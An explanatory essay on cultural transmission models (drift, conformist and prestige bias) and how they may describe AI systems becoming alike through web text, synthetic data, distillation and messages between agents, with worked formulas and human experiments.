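# Conformist and prestige-biased copying as models of how AI systems become alike

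## Cultural transmission, and how AI systems learn from each other

Dual inheritance theory, a branch of evolutionary anthropology, explains human behaviour through two channels of inheritance, genes and culture, which affect each other. The usual example is milk, which most human adults once could not digest. After some populations took up dairying, a practice that people learn, the genes that let adults digest milk became common among them.

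Cultural transmission also has its own mathematical models, which describe what happens to a population whose members copy one another by a fixed rule. Two of the best-known rules are to copy the majority and to copy people whom others admire. These models are now relevant to AI as well, because AI systems increasingly learn from the output of other AI systems, and a population of copiers can become uniform without anyone planning it.

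### Culture as a change in shares

The models go back to the 1970s, when the geneticist Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and the biologist Marcus Feldman began to write equations for the spread of learned traits in the style of population genetics. They published *Cultural Transmission and Evolution* in 1981. In *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson focused on how people choose what and whom to copy, and worked out how each kind of selectivity changes a population over generations. In this tradition, culture means information that people acquire from other people and that can affect what they do.

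A trait comes in several alternative forms, called variants, such as different names for a child or different ways to tie a knot. K is the number of variants, and p is the share of the population that has a given one. A model is a copying rule that turns this generation's shares into the next generation's. It lets us calculate how the whole population changes from a description of how a single learner copies. This approach requires culture to come in countable pieces, so it suits first names or answers to a multiple-choice question much better than essays.

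The baseline is unbiased copying, in which a learner copies one person at random and so adopts each variant with a probability equal to its current share. A transmission bias is any systematic departure from this baseline ("bias" here does not imply prejudice). Theorists sort these biases by what the learner responds to.

A learner may choose a variant because of its content, its frequency or the person demonstrating it. Sweet and fatty recipes spread because people like the taste, regardless of who cooks them or how many others eat them. A tourist who joins the queue at the fullest restaurant in the street is responding to frequency. Conformist transmission is a frequency bias in which learners adopt the most common variant more often than its share alone would predict. Learners may also respond to the demonstrator, the individual whose behaviour they can copy. A novice angler can copy the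 lure of whoever has the fullest bucket, which is success bias, or the lure of an experienced angler whom everyone else on the pier gathers around and listens to, which is prestige bias, whether or not that angler is catching anything.

In *Modelling cultural evolution*, Jansson (2026) simulated a street of five restaurants to show how much the copying rule matters. The food played no part in guests' choices. In the first version, each new guest chose a restaurant with probability proportional to the number of guests already inside, and seated guests left at random. The crowds became uneven, but no restaurant stayed the fullest throughout the evening. In the second version, guests favoured fuller restaurants more than proportionally, and one restaurant came to dominate.

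### Drift, and a measure of diversity

Unbiased copying leaves each variant's share unchanged on average, but in any particular finite population the shares change by chance.

In a hypothetical village of ten potters, six paint stripes on their pots, three paint dots and one paints waves. Ten apprentices each pick a potter at random (several may pick the same one) and copy that potter's pattern. The chance that none of them picks the wave painter is 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35 percent. If that happens, the wave pattern is lost, and copying alone cannot bring it back. Dots have only about a 3 percent chance of disappearing in that first round. But if each generation copies the last in the same way, eventually only one pattern remains, even though nobody prefers one pattern to another. The remaining pattern will be stripes with probability 0.6, dots with probability 0.3 and waves with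 probability 0.1.

This process is called drift. The variants' shares change at random, and rare variants are lost, because each generation learns from a finite sample of the last. Matthew Hahn and Alexander Bentley found in 2003 that drift approximates the changing popularity of American baby names fairly well.

To follow such losses one needs a number for diversity. The usual choice is H, the probability that two randomly drawn items are different variants:

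H = 1 − Σp²

For the potters, two random draws match with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46, so H, the probability that they differ, is 0.54. H would be zero if all ten painted stripes, and 0.67 if three patterns were equally common. With ten learners, drift removes a tenth of H per generation on average, so the expected H among the apprentices is about 0.49. Population geneticists call H heterozygosity, and Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, applies it to AI models that learn from one another's output.

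A fall in H therefore doesn't prove that anyone is conforming, and neither does a lopsided distribution. A few albums take most of the sales in the pop charts, but Jansson points out that random copying is enough to produce that pattern, so he treats random copying as the null hypothesis for markets where people can see each other's choices. A claim of conformity or prestige bias needs evidence that random copying would not produce.

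### From people to machines

*Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sets out a research programme that joins this body of theory to the study of AI. Joseph Henrich and Richard McElreath, who had both helped to refine the list of transmission biases, were co-authors. The paper covers culture "mediated or generated by machines", and most of its examples show machines influencing people. For instance, professional Go players' decisions were hardly better in 2016 than in 1950. Then AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and human play improved abruptly, partly because players copied the program's moves and partly because they started to find new ones of their own.

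A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the texts in the training set become more probable. Sampling produces text by drawing one token from the model's probabilities, adding it to the existing text and repeating. In-context learning is a change in a model's answers caused by the text in its prompt, with no change to its weights.

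One model's output can reach another through training text that developers collect from the web or have a model write, or through messages that the second model reads while it works.

### Model text on the web

How much of the web is machine-made depends heavily on which pages one counts. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran an AI detector over 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026 for the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* The pages came from Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers use as a source of training text. The detector flagged 10 percent of all the pages and 35 percent of those published since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The 35 percent figure is less reliable because, according to Pew's methodology, only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a publication date that software can read. It therefore rests on at most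 1,500 pages, which are not a random selection.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, used the same archive one month later and estimated that AI had generated or edited text on about 24 percent of all pages, and on 32.8 percent of pages purely in English. The English figure is more than three times Pew's 10 percent. A month of growth cannot explain that gap, and most of it probably comes from the difference in method. Pew counted the pages that one detector flagged. Visokay and colleagues used that detector and a second one, estimated how much machine text each misses and how much human text each wrongly flags, and corrected for these errors. They also left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. Theirs is the better estimate of the true amount, though it is only as good as the benchmark texts that supplied the error rates.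 The trend is less in doubt. The share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with fewer than 5 in the two years before.

The machine text is also unevenly spread. It appears on 27.5 percent of pages from the least-linked domains, which belong to hairdressers, roofing contractors and local clubs, but on 11.6 percent of pages from the few hundred most-linked domains and about 6 percent of pages on .gov and .edu sites. The amount in a new model's training data therefore depends a good deal on how its developers choose pages.

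The share is higher for new material. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found that by mid-2025 roughly 35 percent of newly published websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted. The average similarity in meaning between those sites was 33 percent higher than between the other sites, though the study found no significant sign that writing styles on the web were converging. The similarity in meaning is not good evidence that models copy each other, because a handful of models may have written most of those sites, and texts from the same source tend to resemble each other anyway.

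### Synthetic data and distillation

Developers also deliberately use models to generate training text. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual reasons: the supply of human writing is limited, synthetic text costs less than annotated human text, and developers can control its style, difficulty and coverage.

The mildest form of training on synthetic data uses rephrased text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a model rewrites existing web pages, keeping their subject matter but changing the wording, and developers mix the results with original web text. At the other extreme, *It's All Training* (2026) reports on models pretrained entirely on synthetic data. One of them, with 600 million parameters, scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests than two otherwise identical models trained on Wikipedia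 and on educational documents, even though those two had also received extra training in the answer format. Results like these give developers little reason to limit their use of synthetic data.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In cultural transmission terms, the teacher is the demonstrator. The chipmaker NVIDIA documents the practice for a large open model released in June 2026. The technical report, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), describes pretraining on 20 trillion tokens, the largest block of which mixes filtered web pages with synthetic ones. The model card (NVIDIA, 2026) names the models that wrote many of the synthetic sets, including Alibaba's Qwen3, several DeepSeek models and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The specialised synthetic sets total 660 billion tokens, between 4 and 5 percent of the 14.8 trillion that the card counts. That total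 excludes synthetic web text.

Machine text plays a larger part in post-training, when developers turn a predictor of text into an assistant. NVIDIA fine-tuned the model on synthetic code, mathematics, science and instructions, including worked solutions from strong teacher models. More than ten specialised teacher models then gave token-by-token guidance on text the model had generated. The card gives no overall percentage of synthetic data. Gilestro says that over 98 percent of post-training data is synthetic "in documented cases", but that number matches one NVIDIA published in 2024 for an older model, Nemotron-4 340B, and is too old to represent current practice.

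Synthetic data can pass on a teacher model's political views along with the worked solutions a company wants. According to the card, NVIDIA audited its synthetic data and found that some teachers occasionally produced reasoning that sided with particular political entities or promoted nationalistic narratives. The company removed these examples with keyword filters, which catch only wording that someone anticipated.

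Developers can then use the same text to train other student models. The report *EngGPT2* (2026) lists among its model's training data an NVIDIA dataset generated largely by Qwen3 and DeepSeek models. NVIDIA's *Data for Agents* (2026) warns that if every model learns from one narrow pool of data, nobody should be surprised when they "start to feel the same".

### Messages between agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task over many steps. Agents that work in teams read what other agents have written, such as plans, criticisms and votes. Reading does not change the model's weights, so whatever an agent picks up this way lasts only while the text remains in its context, unless a developer later trains a model on the transcript. Gilestro describes models that exchange messages as a society in space and models that learn from their predecessors' output as a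 society in time. A new generation of models takes months, while ten agents can get through ten rounds of discussion in minutes.

Training on web text resembles unbiased copying because it aims to reproduce the frequencies in the data, but developers filter the data first and may sharpen the output afterwards. Distillation resembles copying a leader, except that the developer, not the student, picks the leader. Messages between agents allow the clearest test of which copying rule, if any, applies. An experimenter can show an agent nine messages in favour of one answer and one in favour of another, then check whether it chooses the majority answer more than nine times in ten, after allowing for the answer it would have given alone.

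## Conformist transmission: copying the majority more often than it occurs

Conformist transmission, in Boyd and Richerson's sense, means that a newcomer's chance of copying the majority is greater than the majority's share of the group. *Copy-the-majority of instances or individuals?* gives the example of a majority that contains 70 percent of a group, which a newcomer must have a more than 70 percent chance of joining. By the same definition, an AI agent that sees nine messages for an answer and one against is conforming only if it gives that answer more than nine times in ten. An agent that gives it exactly nine times in ten behaves as if it had picked one message at random and copied it.

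The theory depends on the difference between copying the majority and copying it more often than it occurs. If learners adopt a 60 percent variant 60 percent of the time, most of them end up in the majority, and an onlooker would say that they follow the crowd. Yet the variant stays at 60 percent in the next generation, apart from some drift. If they adopt it 62 percent of the time, its share rises to 62 percent and keeps growing in later generations, and the minority variant gradually disappears. If they adopt it 57 percent of the time, they are anticonformists by the strict definition, even though most of them still side with the majority, and the population moves towards an even split.

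### Cases that look like conformity

Most people associate the word conformity with Solomon Asch, who popularised it in the 1950s. As Nöbel, Jacquet and colleagues (2022) recount in *Conformity in mate choice*, Asch gave people a simple visual task and found that some abandoned their own judgement when the rest of the group disagreed with them. Conformist transmission is different because the learner in the models has no answer yet and is looking for one, while Asch's subjects already had an answer and gave it up under pressure. His subjects also gave in much less often than an unbiased copier, who would have followed the unanimous group every time.

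Social psychologists separate two motives for siding with a majority. Normative influence is the wish to avoid disapproval, and informational influence is the inference that so many people probably know something. Nöbel and colleagues illustrate the second with a tourist who tries durian, despite its revolting smell, because everyone in the market is eating it. Boyd and Richerson's definition concerns only how the probability of adopting a behavior depends on the share of people who already have it, whatever their motive.

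An information cascade is harder to distinguish from conformist transmission. Suppose diners arrive one by one at two adjacent restaurants, and each has a private hint about which is better, correct two times in three. The first diner follows the hint. The second does the same if the two hints agree, and tosses a coin if they conflict. If both choose the left-hand restaurant, the third should go there too, even with a hint that favours the right-hand one, because the two earlier choices outweigh a single hint. Everyone after that also goes left, so their choices add no new information about which restaurant is better. There is a 22 percent chance that the first two diners pick the worse restaurant and everyone else follows them.

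The diners in this story choose alike because of the order in which they arrive and because they reason sensibly from scarce evidence, not because any of them favours majorities as such. Their uniformity is fragile because, as Nöbel and colleagues point out, a published rating would let later diners ignore the early mistake. By contrast, a learner who simply gives extra weight to whatever is common would have no reason to change course.

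"Majority" is also ambiguous because it can mean most of the people or most of the recommendations. Suppose one person recommends restaurant A six times and four others each recommend restaurant B once. Restaurant A gets six of the ten recommendations, but four of the five people recommend restaurant B. A learner who counts recommendations will therefore copy a different majority from one who counts people, though both may be conformists.

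### The model with three demonstrators

Boyd and Richerson's standard model has two variants. Each learner observes three demonstrators, drawn at random from the previous generation, and adopts one of the variants they show. If all three agree, the learner copies them. If they split two to one, an unbiased copier would side with the pair two times in three, and a conformist does so more often. The conformity coefficient D sets how much more often. With p as the share of one variant, there are four possible samples:

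| Demonstrators with the variant | Chance of drawing this sample | Chance that the learner adopts the variant |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | p³ | 1 |
| 2 | 3p²(1 − p) | 2/3 + D/3 |
| 1 | 3p(1 − p)² | 1/3 − D/3 |
| 0 | (1 − p)³ | 0 |

To get the share in the next generation, p', multiply the last two columns row by row and add up the results:

p' = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)(2/3 + D/3) + 3p(1 − p)²(1/3 − D/3)

The terms without D are p³ + 2p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)², which is simply p. This is the unbiased part, and it leaves the share where it was. The terms with D are Dp²(1 − p) − Dp(1 − p)². Taking out the common factor gives

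p' = p + D p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The factor 2p − 1 is the variant's lead over its rival. It is positive for the majority variant and negative for the minority one, so the common variant grows and the rare one shrinks. The factor p(1 − p) appears because conformity can only act on a sample that contains both variants, and such samples become rare as the population approaches uniformity.

When D is 1, the learner always copies the majority of the three. A variant that starts at 60 percent then rises to 64.8, 71.6, 80.3, 89.9 and 97.2 percent over five generations. Its share grows fastest, by nearly 10 points per generation, when it is about 79 percent. A smaller D slows the rise, which takes about fifty generations when D is 0.1.

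The rule makes it very hard for a new variant to spread. If one person in a hundred holds a variant and D is 1, its expected share in the next generation is 0.03 percent, because a learner must encounter at least two holders in a sample of three. The formula has no term for quality, so being better does not help a variant spread.

### More than two variants

First names and pottery patterns come in more than two forms. Denton, Liberman and Feldman (2022), in *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity*, extended the model to any number of variants. With three demonstrators, the only new kind of sample is one in which all three differ, and then the learner picks one of them at random. The share of variant i changes to

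p_i' = p_i + D p_i (p_i − Σp_j²)

The sum of squared shares is the probability that two randomly drawn items match, or 1 − H. A variant therefore gains if its share exceeds this probability and loses if its share is below it. The sum was 0.46 for the ten potters in the earlier example, so only stripes, at 60 percent, can gain. With D at 1, the expected shares of stripes, dots and waves in the next generation are 68.4, 25.2 and 6.4 percent, and H falls from 0.54 to 0.46.

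A variant doesn't need more than half the population to win. At shares of 40, 35 and 25 percent, the sum of squares is 0.345, so the leader grows. The runner-up also grows very slightly at first, at the expense of the third, then declines as the leader's share rises. Denton and colleagues proved that whichever variant starts with the largest share takes over the whole population, for any number of demonstrators, as long as learners conform whatever sample they see.

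Exact ties are the exception. If two variants start tied for first place, each ends up with half the population and all the others disappear. But this outcome is unstable because the slightest lead for either variant grows, and in a finite population drift will eventually create that lead.

Anticonformity, with D below zero, instead brings all the variants to equal shares, so a model's predictions depend on counting the variants correctly. Denton and colleagues imagine farmers who use two fertilisers equally when a third comes on the market. If a model has only two variants, "the new one" and "the rest", it predicts that weakly anticonformist farmers will adopt the new product until its share reaches one half. The correct share is one third, and with a thousand products it would be one thousandth.

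With more demonstrators, anticonformity can become strong enough to overshoot. Learners avoid a common variant so strongly that it becomes rare, then the next generation favours it because it is rare, and it becomes common again. In one simulation with three variants and fifteen demonstrators, one variant ended up staying at about 33 percent while the other two swapped between about 26 and 41 percent every generation, indefinitely. In another, where anticonformity was close to its maximum for every sample, the shares fluctuated chaotically and never settled into a repeating pattern.

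Learners may also conform to some samples and not to others. Denton and colleagues cite an experiment in which female fruit flies saw other females mate with males painted pink or green. The observers chose the majority's colour more than 60 percent of the time when 60 percent of the other females had chosen it, but less than 83 percent of the time when 83 percent had. Fashions may work in a similar way, since a style loses some of its appeal once everyone has it. Such mixed rules can have stable outcomes that pure conformity prevents. For example, two variants can share the population permanently while a third dies out, even if all three started with different shares.

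### The exponent form

The restaurant simulation in which one restaurant came to dominate used a different formula. Jansson raised each restaurant's number of guests to a power and then rescaled the results so that they summed to one. In terms of shares,

p_i' = p_i^a / Σp_j^a

where a is the conformity exponent. At a = 1 this is unbiased copying, above 1 it is conformist and below 1 anticonformist. Firth, Albery and colleagues (2020), in *Analysing the Social Spread of Behaviour*, built a two-variant version into a method for tracking how new behaviours spread through animal groups. It gives researchers a convenient test, because an estimated exponent whose whole confidence interval lies above 1 is evidence of conformity.

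With two variants, the exponent form and the three-demonstrator formula can give almost the same results. Close to an even split, the three-demonstrator formula multiplies a small lead by 1 + D/2, and the exponent form multiplies it by a. D = 1 therefore corresponds to a = 1.5, and under both a variant at 60 percent rises to 64.8 percent in the next generation.

The two rules differ in how strong conformity can be. The three-demonstrator rule is strongest when a learner always copies the two demonstrators who agree. The example in Henrich and Boyd's (1998) *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences*, a rise from 60 to 65 percent in a generation, is already about as much as this rule can produce. The exponent has no upper limit, and at a = 10 a variant would jump from 60 to 98 percent in one step.

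The gap is also wide when there are many variants. If one variant has 2 percent of the population and 98 others have 1 percent each, the three-demonstrator rule with D = 1 raises the leader's share only to 2.02 percent, because three random demonstrators rarely include two who match, and without a match there is no majority to copy. The exponent form with a = 1.5 raises it to 2.8 percent. That form assumes that learners know the shares in the whole population and can respond to a lead that a sample of three would almost never show. The choice of formula makes little difference for yes-or-no questions, but for names or phrasings it can determine whether conformity has any noticeable effect.

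Neither formula is an established law of behaviour. In *Symmetric conformity functions make decision-making processes independent of the distribution of learning strategies*, Jędrzejewski and Hernández (2024) note that researchers still disagree about the general form. They distinguish symmetric rules from non-symmetric ones. A rule is symmetric if the chance of switching to a variant held by a share x of one's peers and the chance of switching to one held by the remaining 1 − x add up to one. Both formulas above are symmetric when there are two variants. A learner who switches only when three sampled peers all hold the other variant follows a non-symmetric rule, because they keep their current variant when the sample is split.

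In many populations, some members copy and others judge for themselves. Jędrzejewski and Hernández proved that under a symmetric rule, the long-run shares depend only on the average amount of independent judgement, so they are the same whether everyone thinks independently a fifth of the time or a fifth of the people always do. Under a non-symmetric rule, the shares can differ between these two cases.

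### Uniform inside, different from each other

Conformity makes the members of a group alike, but it can also keep neighbouring groups different from each other. Henrich and Boyd were interested in this second effect. Anthropologists had long known that cultural boundaries survive even when people regularly marry, migrate and visit across them, whereas unbiased copying should erase those boundaries.

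Henrich and Boyd imagine two neighbouring peoples with different ideas about the proper bride price. In each group, 95 percent of people learn their ideas at home and 5 percent learn them from the other group. If everyone copies without bias, the difference between the groups shrinks by 10 percent every generation. (Henrich and Boyd put it at 5 percent, which would be right if only one group learned from the other.) Eventually both groups have the same mixture of ideas, with as much disagreement within each group as in the two combined.

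A calculation from the three-demonstrator model shows what conformity changes. Take two groups of equal size and set D = 1. In each group, a fraction m of the learners observe three demonstrators from the other group, and the rest observe three from their own. Write f(p) for the share that conformist copying produces from a share p, so that f(p) = p + p(1 − p)(2p − 1). Then

p₁' = (1 − m) f(p₁) + m f(p₂)

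and the same holds for the second group with the subscripts exchanged.

Suppose that 95 percent of the first group and 5 percent of the second have variant A, and that m is 10 percent. The first group's share falls to 89 percent, then to 88 and 87, and settles at about 85. The second group's rises from 5 percent to about 15. From then on, learning from the other group brings in some of the foreign variant each generation, and conformist copying removes the same amount. With unbiased copying and the same exchange, the two groups would be at 55 and 45 percent after ten generations and still converging.

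The exact split follows from setting p₂ = 1 − p₁ and requiring that the shares stop changing. If x is the distance of the first group's share from one half, then x² = ½(3/2 − 1/(1 − 2m)). For m = 0.1 this gives x² = 1/8, so x is 0.354 and the shares are 85.4 and 14.6 percent.

Even when a split between the two groups is possible, a small disturbance can end it. Suppose chance slightly raises the share of variant A in both groups at once. In the next generation, that increase is multiplied by 6p(1 − p). When p is 85.4 percent, the factor is 0.75, so the increase dies away. With more exchange, the two groups' shares are closer together and the factor is higher. It reaches 1 when m is one eighth and the split has narrowed to 79 and 21 percent. When m is above one eighth, any imbalance grows, and the variant with the larger combined share takes over both groups.

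As exchange increases from zero to 12.5 percent, the groups become a little more mixed but remain clearly distinct. Exchange slightly above this tipping point, if it continues long enough, eliminates both the difference between the groups and one of the two variants. The tipping point is m = D/(2(3 + D)), so it is lower when conformity is weaker. With D at 0.2, it is only about 3 percent.

Conformity preserves a difference between groups only if they start with different majorities. Two isolated groups that start with 52 and 48 percent of members using one of two variants will move to opposite extremes, while two that start at 52 and 55 percent will end up identical. Denton and colleagues add that in some versions of the two-variant model, more conformity reduces the differences between groups, and that nobody has worked out the case of many variants.

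Henrich and Boyd also consider the other main possible explanations for differences between real groups. Environment is the least convincing. Before 1820 the Nuer and the Dinka lived next to each other in southern Sudan with the same technology, yet the Dinka kept about nine cows per bull and the Nuer two. The Nuer then conquered much of the Dinka's land. After a century there, no Nuer had become Dinka, though many Dinka had taken up Nuer practices. Punishment of people who break local norms is harder to rule out, as are customs that only work if everyone shares them, such as driving on one side of the road. Henrich and Boyd accept that these can operate alongside conformity. Their model predicts that boundaries between groups will persist, but persistence is therefore only weak evidence that conformity is the cause.

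### What people do in experiments

To test whether people conform in the technical sense, researchers have to vary how common a variant is and measure how often people adopt it. Morgan, Rendell and colleagues (2011) did this in *The evolutionary basis of human social learning* as part of four experiments, in which nearly all the subjects were students at the University of St Andrews. In the most informative experiment, 57 people saw 24 pairs of shapes for four seconds each and judged whether each pair showed the same shape from different angles or two different shapes. After each judgment, they rated their confidence from 1 to 7, saw the answers of up to twelve demonstrators and then answered again.

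If people conform, plotting their chance of adopting an answer against the share of demonstrators who give it should produce an S-shaped curve, below the diagonal for minority answers and above it for majority ones. Morgan and colleagues found this shape only when there were many demonstrators and the subject had little confidence in their first answer. Even then, people switched disproportionately often only when more than a bare majority of demonstrators disagreed with them, whereas in the model a bare majority is enough.

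The reason seems to be that the subjects had opinions of their own. Morgan and colleagues statistically separated the effect of the demonstrators from that of the subject's first answer. The demonstrators' effect had the conformist form, but the first answer often outweighed it, so a person can give majorities extra weight and still not behave like a conformist. Morgan and colleagues suspect that reliance on one's own judgment also explains the low rate of copying in Asch's experiments, where the task was so easy that subjects had good reason to trust their own eyes.

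Both of these experiments offered few possible answers. In *The when and who of social learning and conformist transmission* (2016), Muthukrishna, Morgan and Henrich varied the number of answers. They analysed data from 74 participants, mostly students in Vancouver, who saw between two and six lines for three seconds and had to pick the longest. Participants then saw the real choices of the others in their session of 5 to 11 people and chose again for money.

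People followed others much more often when they had more options. They changed their answer a little over 10 percent of the time with two lines and almost 30 percent with six. Muthukrishna and colleagues also fitted a curve to estimate what share of the others had to choose a line before a participant was as likely as not to choose it too. That share was 75 percent with two lines, 50 percent with four and 35 percent with six. The drop makes sense because half the votes is the chance level with two lines but three times the chance level with six.

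Muthukrishna and colleagues found a conformist bias in 97 percent of participants in their experiment with two to six lines, and in 85 percent in a second experiment that always had two (91 percent after correcting for noise they had added to the social information). But they counted people as conformist if their fitted curve was steep enough, and a steep curve can still lie below the diagonal. With two lines, for example, a participant who saw 80 percent of the others choose a line had a 59 percent chance of switching to it, which is less than proportional. With six lines, the chance was over 99.9 percent. The experiment is therefore good evidence of strict conformity when there are many options. With two options, participants responded sharply to majorities but started from a strong attachment to their own first answer, much as Morgan and colleagues had found.

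Other experiments have failed to find the bias. Claidière, Bowler and Whiten (2012), in *Evidence for Weak or Linear Conformity but Not for Hyper-Conformity*, invited zoo visitors to answer questions on cards, either in writing or with a drawing, and varied the proportion of written and drawn cards already on display. The visitors' choices responded to the display, but no more than proportionally. Muthukrishna and colleagues mention two further studies with negative results and object that neither had a right answer or rewarded people for finding it. Part of this objection also applies to the zoo experiment, since a drawing is no more correct than a written answer. But plenty of culture, including names and fashions, has no right answer either. The safest reading is that people conform in the strict sense when a question has a right answer that they can't easily find for themselves, and that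 elsewhere their copying is often close to proportional.

### Two thousand years of papal names

Laboratory sessions last an hour, but the models describe many generations. Lappo and Rosenberg (2026) used a much longer record, the names of 265 popes, in *Quo nomine vis vocari?* ("By what name do you wish to be called?", the question put to each new pope). The popes have used only 81 different names, the most popular of them 21 times.

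In the baseline model, a new pope either invents a name or takes the name of an earlier pope picked at random. Lappo and Rosenberg tested whether the counts of the names were more lopsided or more even than this model would produce. They repeated the test after each pope from the 44th onwards, using the whole list up to then. The counts were compatible with random copying in 83 of these 222 tests. In the other 139, they were too lopsided, which is a deviation in the direction of conformity.

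They then used the exponent form, raising each name's count to a power. For recent centuries, exponents of 1.11 and 1.25 fit the record, while exponents of 1.43 and above are too conformist to fit it. An exponent of 1.25 is a fairly mild bias. It makes a name with 21 earlier uses about 45 times as likely to be chosen as a name with one, compared with 21 times under unbiased copying.

A separate analysis of 200-year periods found a temporary shift to anticonformity in the eleventh to thirteenth centuries. Between 1046 and 1144, 13 of 17 popes were the second of their name. Popes named John or Benedict had dominated the preceding period, and the new popes may have chosen much older names to distance themselves from it. Lappo and Rosenberg think that popes might otherwise have ended up reusing just a handful of names.

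The 139 results in favour of conformity are weaker evidence than they seem, because each test includes all the earlier popes and so the results largely repeat one another. The first pope known to have changed his name was John II in 533, so the names before his reflect what parents called their sons rather than what popes chose. Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues argue in *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures* (2016) that conformity can't be inferred from popularity records alone. A few names might dominate because popes prefer common names, or because they admire the same few predecessors. Leo XIV, elected in 2025, said that he wished to continue on the path of Leo XIII, a reason that doesn't depend on how many earlier popes were called Leo.

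## Prestige bias: copying those whom others admire or attend to

Prestige bias is a tendency to copy people who already receive deference or attention from others. It is one form of copying that depends on who carries a variant, regardless of how common the variant is. Leo XIV's choice of name is an example of this broader kind of copying, because he chose it mainly for Leo XIII and could have done so even if no other pope had used the name.

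The standard theory comes from *The evolution of prestige* (Henrich and Gil-White, 2001). Skill varies, so a novice does better copying the most skilled person available than copying someone at random. Spending time close to that person lets the novice copy more fully and accurately. Novices therefore offer deference, such as praise, favours and gifts, in exchange for access. Once many learners do this, anyone can see who receives the most deference. A newcomer who can't yet tell good pottery from bad can still see which workshop is full of apprentices and start there.

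This saves the newcomer a lot of effort, but the cue is only as good as the judgment of the people who chose that workshop earlier.

### How prestige differs from success, dominance and conformity

Learners with a prestige bias copy people whom others admire or attend to, rather than choosing by results as they would with a success bias. Both biases often lead learners to copy the same person. In Henrich and Gil-White's theory, prestige is useful because it is a proxy for success that learners can't observe directly. For example, patients can't easily compare surgeons' results, but they can find out which surgeon other doctors recommend.

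Dominance is rank won by force or threat. Brand and Mesoudi (2019), in *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups*, explain that people defer to dominant people out of fear but to prestigious people voluntarily, because they want to learn from them. An angler who bullies others off the best spot on the pier has high rank, but that gives nobody a reason to copy his lure.

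Prestige bias differs from conformity most importantly in its effect on a population. Suppose that in the village of ten potters, the one who paints waves is famous because her pots never crack. Half of the apprentices copy her, and the other half each copy one of the ten potters at random. The expected share of waves rises from 10 percent to 55 percent in the next generation. Under the strongest conformity in the three-demonstrator model, it would have fallen to 6.4 percent.

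The waves on the potter's pots don't affect cracking, which depends on how she prepares her clay. Her apprentices don't know that, so they copy both the preparation and the waves. Prestige can spread any variant a leader happens to carry, even a rare and useless one.

### Cues from the person and cues from the audience

*Formalising prestige bias* (Nakata, Masumi and Toya, 2024) divides prestige cues into two kinds. First-order cues belong to the demonstrator, such as a job title, an academic degree, certain clothes or a confident manner. Second-order cues come from how other people behave towards the demonstrator, such as how long they watch and how often they copy.

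A learner who chooses whom to copy by title ignores what other learners do. When learners use second-order cues, each person who copies a demonstrator makes that demonstrator more attractive to the next learner. Nakata and colleagues compare this feedback to conformity, but with learners following the majority's choice of person instead of the majority's variant.

Even small children seem to use second-order cues. Chudek, Heller and colleagues (2012) showed three- and four-year-olds two adults, one of whom bystanders had watched for ten seconds while ignoring the other. The odds that a child learned from the watched adult were more than twice the odds for the ignored one. But Brand, Heap and colleagues (2020) report in *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige in an online social learning task* that a second study, with more children, found them no more likely to copy irrelevant actions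 from a prestigious adult than from one without prestige. This counts somewhat against the idea that learners copy everything a leader does. It counts less against the copying of neutral habits, such as painting a particular pattern, because a child may see that an action is pointless but has no such reason to reject the pattern.

### Fewer demonstrators, faster drift

Nakata and colleagues simulated 100 agents, each of whom carries one of two equally good traits. In every round, each agent picks a demonstrator and copies that demonstrator's trait. It may then switch to the other trait by chance, which the model calls mutation. In the version with fixed prestige, ten agents have a prestige of 10 and the other ninety have a prestige of 1. The selection rule in *Formalising prestige bias* is

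q_k = v_k^ξ / Σv_j^ξ

where q_k is the probability that a learner picks agent k, v_k is that agent's prestige, and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the strength of the bias. It has the same form as the rule with the conformity exponent, applied to people instead of variants. At ξ = 0 all agents are equally likely demonstrators, and at ξ = 1 learners pick them in proportion to their prestige.

The effective number of demonstrators measures how concentrated the copying is. It is one divided by the sum of the squared copying shares. At ξ = 1 the prestige values add up to 190, so each prestigious agent receives 10/190 of the copying and each ordinary agent 1/190. The sum of squares is

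10 × (10/190)² + 90 × (1/190)² = 0.0302

This is the probability that two learners pick the same demonstrator. One divided by 0.0302 is about 33, so diversity shrinks as fast as it would if everyone copied at random from 33 equally popular agents. The same calculation for other strengths of bias gives these values:

| Strength of bias (ξ) | Copying that goes to the ten prestigious agents | Effective number of demonstrators | Average loss of H per round |
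|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100 | 1.0% |
| 0.4 | 22% | 87 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 53% | 33 | 3.0% |
| Very large | 100% | 10 | 10% |

Without mutation, unbiased copying among 100 agents takes about 69 rounds to halve H. With 33 effective demonstrators it takes about 23.

If prestige has no connection with the traits, each trait's chance of eventually taking over still equals its starting share, as it did for the potters' patterns, but prestige changes how soon one of them takes over. An observer who saw only the outcome might well credit the winning trait with some special quality, especially if it was very rare before others copied it from a leader.

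The effective number is also easy to calculate outside a simulation, for example from the share of a training set that each teacher model wrote.

### Fixed prestige and earned prestige

In the second version of the simulation, an agent's prestige is the number of times others have picked it. All agents start equal, and differences arise by chance. Nakata and colleagues ran each setting 100 times for 1,000 rounds and compared the two versions.

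When the mutation rate was 0.05 percent, one trait dominated almost all the time under both fixed and earned prestige. When it was 1 percent, no trait dominated under fixed prestige, and the shares kept fluctuating. Under earned prestige, one trait still dominated, but the other frequently replaced it, sometimes in a single round. At ξ = 1, shares could change by 80 to 100 percentage points in a single round.

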